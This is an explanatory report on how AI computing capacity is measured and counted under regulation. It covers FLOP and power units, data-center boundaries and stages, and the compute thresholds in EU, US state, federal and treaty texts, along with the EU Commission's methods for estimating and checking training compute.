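# Defining and counting AI computing capacity for regulation

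## What computing capacity is and why rules need to count it

In AI policy, computing capacity, or "compute", is the ability of a set of machines to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The arithmetic is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but a large model needs so much of it that developers buy specialized processors by the hundred thousand and put them in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city. Some government rules now attach duties to models whose training took more than a set number of operations, and others limit who may buy fast chips. Regulators need a number to apply these rules, and that number depends on the choice of what to count.

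### From the chip to the grid

The smallest unit usually counted is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. A server, or node, is a box that holds several chips along with memory, networking parts, fans and ordinary processors that coordinate the work. Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times what a rack in a non-AI data center commonly uses, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

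A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different locations. One building can also hold several clusters.

The physical units above the rack are the data hall (a room full of racks), the building and the site. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, for example, has eight buildings, each with about 50,000 chips, and a state filing for the second building lists four data halls. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computing equipment in each building at 103 megawatts (MW), or 103,000 kW. Power reaches the campus through a 200 MW substation and a larger one of 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), and gas turbines on the site supply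 more. The grid connection limits how much power a site can take from the public network, which may be more or less than the machines inside can use.

### One server, five quantities

NVIDIA sells a server with eight H100 chips and a maximum power of 10.2 kW. This server illustrates the differences between five quantities that people often confuse.

| Quantity | Unit | This server |
|---|---|---|
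| Stock of hardware | AI chips | 8 |
| Speed | FLOP/s | 1.58 × 10^16 |
| Work | FLOP | 1.37 × 10^21 in a day at full speed |
| Power | MW | 0.0102 at most |
| Energy | MWh | 0.245 in a day at maximum power |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic calculation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these calculations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has traveled and FLOP/s to its speed. Energy and power are related in the same way. A megawatt is a rate, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour.

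The speed in the table depends on the number format and on whether the chip uses sparsity, meaning it skips operations on zeros. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for one H100 at FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits. At FP16, the chip runs at half that speed. NVIDIA's figure also assumes sparsity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves NVIDIA's figure because, as far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use sparsity. Eight chips at the halved speed give the figure above.

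Chips, speed and power describe the server at any moment. Work and energy add up for as long as it runs, so a figure for either must state the period it covers. At full speed this server would need about 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 7,300 servers of the same kind would need a day. Real runs reach only part of the rated speed, so both would take longer. A limit on FLOP therefore does not limit how many chips a company owns, and regulators cannot tell what a company has trained by counting its chips.

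The power row gives the server's maximum draw, which it rarely reaches. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements of one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from larger runs. Even heavy training drew on average no more than 76% of the maximum, or about 7.75 kW (0.186 MWh a day). Estimates based on the rated maximum were off by 27–37%.

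It is easy to mistake a figure for a whole server for a figure for its chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a January 2026 briefing for the US Congress, cites a training run on eight advanced chips and gives 7.92 kW as the median power "consumed by the chips". It also puts the maximum for such a chip at 700 watts. Eight of them could draw at most 5.6 kW, so the 7.92 kW is almost certainly the power drawn by the whole server.

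### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and several universities, argued that compute is a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or finished models because it is physical. Data, algorithms and models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate and pass on. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and a supplier can refuse to ship them. A few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few companies to deal with. Large-scale training also takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide.

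The power requirement further limits who can build large AI data centers. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation and about 90% of Britain's. The cooling equipment at these sites is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Compute matters for regulation because it is linked to what a model can do. Scaling laws are the measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error, which falls quite smoothly as compute rises. Ability at real tasks rises too, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can also estimate training compute before the run starts, when there is no finished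 model to test. And because frontier runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold does not cover universities and small companies.

There are serious objections to compute thresholds. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, and older estimates cited in the law journal article suggest that this efficiency doubles every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with compute just under a fixed threshold can, after three years, match one that would have needed 16 times as much when the threshold was set. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can add abilities with little extra compute. Sastry and colleagues also list specialized models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. The article concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, which seems to be the most it can do, and that regulators need a way to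 update it.

A filter based on computing power requires a way to measure it. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is a fair description of one chip on a test bench but much less true of a training run. According to the law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large general dataset, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data.

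### Unit, boundary, stage and period

Anyone who reports computing capacity has to decide which unit to use, what to include, whether to count existing hardware or planned purchases, and what date or period the count covers, even if they don't state these choices.

The most visible choice in counting capacity is the unit, and converting between units requires assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment, or typically $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole facility. An official converting a company's $30 billion budget into gigawatts would get about 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the rate used.

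That difference comes from the boundary, the line around what a count includes. The two boundaries that matter most for power are critical IT load, which is the power for the computing equipment alone, and facility power, which covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The industry's standard ratio between the two, power usage effectiveness, has its own problems. Even a meter on a single server counts some cooling as computing, since Newkirk and colleagues point out that the eight-chip server has 12 fan modules inside it. Some boundaries are narrower than critical IT load. The owner of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, reported 210 MW of "compute power" for its first cluster there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the servers alone and estimates 239 MW with other IT equipment included.

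Trade news can confuse critical IT load with gross power. Galaxy, which is turning a former bitcoin mine in Texas called Helios into an AI data center, describes its contract with the cloud company CoreWeave as 526 MW of critical IT load, equal to 800 MW of gross power. *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy's Helios site* (Harper, 2026) reported the same contract as 800 MW of critical IT load, which overstates the IT load by about half.

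A site's or company's capacity also depends on the stage at which it is counted. A company can plan capacity, secure it by contract, connect it to power, and then run chips on it, and months or years can pass between steps. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle first among operating sites, with 1,037 MW of IT power, and Abilene third. By planned capacity, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is first with 2,263 MW, and Abilene is not in the top five.

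Two figures for operating capacity at the Abilene site in April 2026 differed threefold because of both boundary and stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI had counted four buildings and Oracle's figure matched two, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining difference comes from the boundary, because Epoch AI's figure was facility power and 200 MW fits the IT load of two buildings. Epoch AI later moved its date for the other two buildings to May.

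People argue least about the period a figure covers, but it causes many errors. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, or an average of about 20 GW over the year. Comparing that average with a list of site capacities would be wrong because AI data centers typically consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

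### One announced site, several honest numbers

Another Stargate campus is going up in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene. Its developer, Vantage, puts it at 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's April report lists the same campus at about 2 GW, because it counts facility power and allows for a hot climate and a cooling system that saves water but uses more electricity. A count of the machines running there in July 2026 would have been zero.

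Several capacity figures can be correct for the same data center. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI expects the first building to bring 140 MW of IT power into operation in August 2027, five buildings to reach 700 MW in March 2028, and the full 1.4 GW to arrive in November 2028. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building to the tenant in late 2026. Epoch AI's August 2027 date adds six months for installation to the February 2027 end of construction listed in Texas records.

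Counting chips also leaves the campus's capacity uncertain. Epoch AI converts hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its speed. In April it estimated from the trend in chip efficiency that the finished campus would hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents. By July it had lowered the estimate to 3.6 million, based on specific future Nvidia chips. A regulator who relied on grid connections might miss the campus, at least at first, because the April report lists on-site gas as the campus's only power source.

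### How a bad count damages a rule

Miscounting computing capacity can put a site or developer on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. Suppose a law required every site of 1 GW or more to register. Abilene, which Epoch AI believes reached its full size in November 2026, has about 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power. Whether it must register would depend on which kind of power the law meant, and the drafters may not have specified. Similarly, suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on its final pre-training run and 2 × 10^24 on synthetic data and fine-tuning. Its model falls below 10^25 FLOP under the usual convention but not under the EU's wording, which also counts the synthetic data and fine-tuning. A count that is too low can leave a model that may need testing untested, while one that is too high can burden the smaller developers that a threshold is supposed to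 spare.

The other kind of damage is harder to notice because no one has crossed a threshold. People compare figures that look alike but measure different things. Epoch AI lists a Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, at 1.4 GW, the same figure that Vantage gives for the site in Shackelford County, Texas. But the Michigan figure is facility power, and Epoch AI expects 2.9 million H100-equivalents there, compared with the 4.2 million it projected for the Texas site in the same report.

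The gap could be far wider between countries. The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* puts the total power approved for Galaxy's Helios data center campus at 1.63 GW. If two countries each had one such campus, and one reported approved power while the other reported the 133 MW of IT load already delivered to the tenant, the first would appear to have about 12 times the capacity of the second.

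## What existing and proposed rules count

Most AI laws that mention computing power count the operations used to train one model. A revoked US order also counted the speed of a cluster, and some proposed treaties would do the same with much lower thresholds. Energy rules count the power of a building. The table shows the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. In the US texts, "operations" means integer or floating-point operations.

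| Instrument | Number | Unit | Boundary | Stage | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | FLOP | One model, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Reached, or known to be coming | Developer | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | FLOP | One model | Training | Developer | In use |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 | Operations | One model | Planned or under way | Developer | Revoked January 2025 |
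| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 | Operations per second | Machines in one data center on a fast network | Being acquired, built or held | Owner | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 790 million | TPP | Chips exported to one country | Shipment, 2025–2027 | Exporter | Rescinded 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; over $500 million a year | Operations; revenue | One model with later training; one company | Training begun or finished | Developer | In force |
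| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; over $500 million a year | Operations; revenue | As in California | Training finished | Developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26; two sets of money tests | Operations; revenue and spending | One model with later training; a company and its affiliates | Training begun or finished | Developer | Before Congress, since revised |
| Treaty proposals | 16 H100 chips to 10^20 FLOP/s; 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP | Chips, speed or work | A cluster or a model | Varies | Varies | Proposals only |
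| EU energy rules | 500 kW | Power | IT equipment in one data center | Installed | Owner or operator | In force |
| US Energy Information Administration | 1 MW | Power | One data center | Operating | Operator | Proposed |
| US grid rules for large loads | 50 MW in some | Power | One customer's connection | Requested or connected | Customer | Varies by grid |

### Laws that count a model's training

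The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act has no formula for when to do so or by how much. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

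The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a much lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce text, speech, images or video. General-purpose models carry documentation duties, while the systemic-risk duties start at 10^25 FLOP.

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's definition, as reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much compute, so the duties can begin before the total passes the threshold. It doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

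Both states also apply a revenue test. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but the heaviest fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill published by the New York State Senate had covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs, however little compute the distillation took. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

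Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws regulate the developers who train models, but not the owners of the computers used for training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's law, a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on compute providers as well, but it never became law.

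### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill for most of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Its definition of a frontier model, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), again uses 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and again adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The money tests are more elaborate than the states' and look back over 36 months:

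- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Spending includes security and evaluation as well as training. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how they handle catastrophic risk. As in the states, whether a developer is covered depends on compute, and how heavily it is regulated depends on financial measures.

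Two details of the July text would cause problems in practice. First, the compute total includes any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as the release of its weights. Releasing weights takes almost no compute, so the definition doesn't help anyone work out which training to add. Second, a new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper hardware brings small developers over the thresholds, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, and that would require a new law from Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill on testing by the Energy Department would let the energy secretary propose any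 new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the revised bill as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December. The others are the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 and which would require a license to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let a Commerce Department center require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, but a limit on it would mean little unless the bill or the center specified how to count it. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline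 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't give a compute threshold.

Hashim and colleagues also report that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the state thresholds now look more likely to last.

Another House bill uses a dollar threshold instead of counting operations. It would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so unlike a FLOP threshold, the bill would leave larger and larger training runs uncovered unless Congress lowered the figure.

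### How many chips make 10^20 FLOP/s

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set reporting thresholds for AI models and computing clusters. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in one data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

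Training thresholds count total operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, makes this mistake when it explains the FLOPs in these thresholds as "floating-point operations per second". A speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would require about 50 billion H100 chips. A cluster running continuously at the order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days.

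The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the number format. The calculation divides 10^20 by the speed of one chip, using NVIDIA's figures for the H100 and halving those that assume sparsity. The last column assumes eight-chip servers that draw at most 10.2 kW each.

| Format | Speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | Chips needed | Maximum server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1.979 × 10^15 | About 50,500 | 64 MW |
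| FP16 | 9.895 × 10^14 | About 101,000 | 129 MW |
| FP32 | 6.7 × 10^13 | About 1.49 million | 1,900 MW |

Counting in FP16 instead of FP8 doubles the number of H100s needed to reach the reporting threshold. Counting in FP32 instead of FP16 multiplies it by almost 15, because the H100's specialized matrix circuits run fastest on shorter formats. If the threshold were counted in FP32, an owner could have built a site with more than twice the IT power of the Abilene campus without having to report it.

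The order didn't name a number format. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip supports, which favors FP8 and a threshold of about 50,000 chips, but "for training AI" suggests the formats developers train in, which vary. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. The draft specified speed "without sparsity" but still didn't name a format. Counting sparsity would have cut the FP8 figure to about 25,000 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

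The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, published that same month, handled precision better. It limited most countries to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so the H100 gets the same score at FP8 and FP16. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

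### Treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements on AI set lower thresholds for clusters, often one for monitoring or licensing and a higher one for a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four of them: those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The other four deal mainly with verification methods.

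| Proposal | Monitored or licensed above | Banned above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100 chips; 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP after the main training run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s; 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s; 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s; 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s; 10^27 FLOP |

The gap between 16 chips and 10^20 FLOP/s is a factor of about 3,000 at FP8, but the first is one proposal's threshold for monitoring and the second is another's threshold for a ban. Thresholds for monitoring or licensing range from 16 to about 500 chips, and the two speed thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of 10. The number of chips that a speed threshold corresponds to also depends on the number format, which Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison doesn't list for any of them. Miotti and colleagues' 10^17 FLOP/s, for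 example, is about 50 H100 chips at FP8 but about 1,500 at FP32. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by stating their threshold in H100s, though an inspector would then need a way to convert every other chip into H100s.

Proposals also differ in how long a cluster within their speed limit would take to reach their limit on total computation. Sixteen H100 chips at full FP8 speed would need about a year to reach the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would ban, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the rule only slowly. A cluster just under Aguirre's ban on speed could reach the banned 10^27 FLOP in about four months, so that proposal would depend much more on licensing clusters below the speed limit.

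A low threshold covers more computing capacity but is harder to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if no one is trying to hide them, but that detection gets sharply worse below that size.

### Rules that count power

Energy rules for data centers set their thresholds in electrical power. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use and related figures each year. The US Energy Information Administration has proposed a 1 MW threshold for its own data collection. Some US grid rules for "large loads", customers big enough to affect the surrounding network, start at 50 MW.

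The EU threshold equals the power draw of about 49 eight-chip H100 servers running at maximum power, or roughly 390 chips. A 50-megawatt grid connection could run about 39,000 chips if all the power went to servers, but fewer in practice because it also supplies the cooling. The 39,000 figure is not far below the revoked order's cluster threshold at FP8.

The resemblance won't last, because newer chips do more computing per watt and a fixed power threshold will therefore correspond to increasingly fast clusters. The energy rules also cover data centers run by banks and video services, not just those run by AI developers. That suits an agency tracking electricity demand, but an AI regulator would still have to find out which data centers train models.

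### Deliberate differences and omissions

Many of these differences exist because the rules have different purposes. An AI developer may rent its chips, and the owner of a data center may never train a model, so a threshold for models need not match one for buildings. The EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 also don't need to be equal, because the EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut, while California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that also meet a revenue test. Converting one threshold into the other by counting chips wouldn't show whether either is set at the right level.

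The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers, whatever their length, and the US texts don't specify a precision either. The omission matters little for a training total, because a given model and dataset need about the same number of multiplications at FP8 as at FP32, though it matters more when a developer estimates the total from chip time. It matters much more for a cluster's speed, where it changed the size of the reportable cluster by a factor of 30. Adding a phrase such as "at FP8 without sparsity" would have removed the ambiguity.

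The California law and FRONTIER's July text don't mention synthetic data, which looks like another omission. The EU adds it to the training total, so the same model could have different totals in the EU and the US.

None of the training thresholds counts the compute used for inference, when a finished model answers questions. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this is a large gap, because a developer can improve results after training by having the model reason for longer or choose among many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. Inference compute would be harder to count than training compute, because the total grows for as long as anyone uses the model and depends on the users as much as on the developer. A threshold for clusters would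 at least cover the hardware used for large-scale inference, but the order that set one is no longer in force, and the state laws don't require owners to report their clusters.

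## What developers' own records can show

A developer knows how large its model is, how much data the model learned from and how long the chips ran, while outsiders usually have to guess. The EU's AI Act therefore leaves the counting of operations to developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give them two methods for doing it. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who don't comply with the Act.

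### Two ways to estimate a training run

The hardware-based method starts from chip time:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilization, the share of that peak speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each stretch and adds the results.

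The architecture-based method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model's structure requires. Training repeats a cycle in which the model makes predictions (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust itself (the backward pass). The developer multiplies the number of these cycles by the operations in each. For many language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

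Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100 chips for 26 days.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware-based, at 50% utilization | 10,000 × 2.25 million seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two results fall on opposite sides of the EU's 10^25 threshold. They differ because the hardware-based estimate uses an assumed 50% of the chips' peak speed, as the Commission does in its own hardware-based examples. If the architecture count is right, these chips ran at about 40%.

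The developer can replace the assumed utilization with a measured one, but the measurement has to be the arithmetic the chips did as a share of what they could have done. Common monitoring software reports a "GPU utilization" that is the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. That figure can be near 100% while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it is capable of. Putting a reading of 95% into the formula would give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the architecture count.

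Peak speed causes a similar problem. The Commission tells developers to count operations of every precision equally, but a chip's peak speed depends on precision, and the formula doesn't specify one. The Commission's H100 example uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, the FP16 speed without sparsity. A developer who trained in FP8 and used the FP8 speed, with the same 50% utilization, would report twice as much compute as the FP16 speed would give for the same arithmetic.

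The shortcut formula in the architecture-based method is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If one parameter in eight is active, entering the total parameter count in the formula overstates the computation about eightfold. The developer has to count only the active parameters or use the longer calculation.

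The Commission calculates compute for eight real, unnamed models, using only one method for each. Its Model H shows how much the methods can differ. Model H has 1 billion parameters and trained for 370,000 H100-hours, from which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the shortcut to give the same result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens. The largest token count among the Commission's other language models is 36 trillion. With that many tokens, Model H would have taken 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure, and its chips would have run at about 16% of peak.

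The Commission doesn't give a token count for Model H, so the gap could have several causes. The chips may have run slowly, which is common when a model is too small to use a fast chip fully, or the hours may include work other than the training itself. An official who saw only the chip-hours would have had no reason to doubt the larger figure.

### The margin of error

Developers may use any estimation method, as long as, in their best judgment, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. When they notify the Commission, they give the total to two significant figures and describe how they reached it.

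In the example above, either figure could be accepted. A report of 9.0 × 10^24 is consistent with a true value as high as 1.17 × 10^25, and a report of 1.1 × 10^25 with one as low as 7.7 × 10^24. Only the higher figure obliges the developer to notify, so a developer close to the threshold has some discretion over which side of it to report, without being dishonest.

A wide margin is easier to defend for estimates made before training. The Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the two-week deadline for notifying starts then. If it doesn't, the developer has to keep monitoring its compute use for as long as it develops the model. A plan made months ahead can easily be off by 30%, but it is less clear why a developer should have the same margin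 after the run, when it has the logs.

### What goes into the total

A 30% margin is small compared with the effect of leaving out a whole stage of training. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

| Compute used for | Included in the 10^25 total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
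| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not required |
| Training the weights of other models merged into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger model from which this one was distilled | Not required |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not required |
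| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

Counting discarded samples can add a lot to a developer's compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. If the model generating the samples is the same size as the one being trained, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10.

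Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores, doesn't have its own entry in the list. Its updates clearly count, because they change the model's parameters. The model's attempts seem to count as well, under either the general rule or the rule on private synthetic data. Training the reward model doesn't count. Reinforcement learning is now a major stage of training, so it should have an explicit entry.

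Failed runs don't count toward the total if they only taught the researchers something. The Commission's examples are synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards and exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training methods. Discarded samples count only if the developer kept something from the same batch.

Distillation is a large exception. A developer can train a very large model and then train a small one on its outputs. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs, if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the large model. The New York State Senate's version of the RAISE Act took the opposite approach.

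Chip time includes everything the chips did, so a developer using the hardware-based method has to subtract the repeated calculations and any failed experiments that ran in the same period. The architecture-based formula includes only the tokens the model trained on, so a developer using it has to add the computation used to generate synthetic data. A careful developer would probably use the formula for pre-training and chip time for the stages that are harder to describe in a formula.

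The Commission defines the total differently for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. This seems to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data, so the same model can have two correct totals under one document.

The total keeps growing after a model is released, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to the model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A company that releases several versions built on one base model can't restart the count for each version. A developer that records each release as a separate product will get lower numbers than the Commission would.

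### Checking a declared total

A regulator that receives a developer's compute total must check whether it is right and whether there are undeclared runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to support the AI Act.

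For a declared run, they suggest comparing the two methods. The developer's parameter and token counts give the computation the run needed, and its chip-hours give the most the chips could have done. Dividing the first by the second gives the utilization the chips must have reached. A result above 100% is impossible, and one of 16%, as for Model H with 36 trillion tokens, needs an explanation. The check works because the inputs come from different records, kept by different people. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the chip-hours without seeing the model or its data.

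Undeclared runs are harder because there is no total to check. Erben and colleagues discuss protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of large clusters. Knowing how many chips a company has doesn't help much. At 50% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, which a company with 100,000 H100s can complete in under two and a half days. An annual total for the company couldn't show whether it had trained one model of that size or thirty.

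Erben and colleagues acknowledge that much of their guidance draws general lessons from limited data and informal talks with AI companies' employees. Of the companies with new reasoning models, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute. The researchers add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They propose including everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models by default, with exclusions only where a developer can point to a clear criterion. The Commission's table of exceptions is similar, though its general rule is broader.

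### Chip-hours by purpose

Counting compute by purpose avoids the problem of finding individual runs, because the developer accounts for all its chip time, not only the runs it declares. A chip-hour is one chip running for an hour, whether it trains a model, serves customers or is assigned to research.

Anthropic published figures of this kind in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

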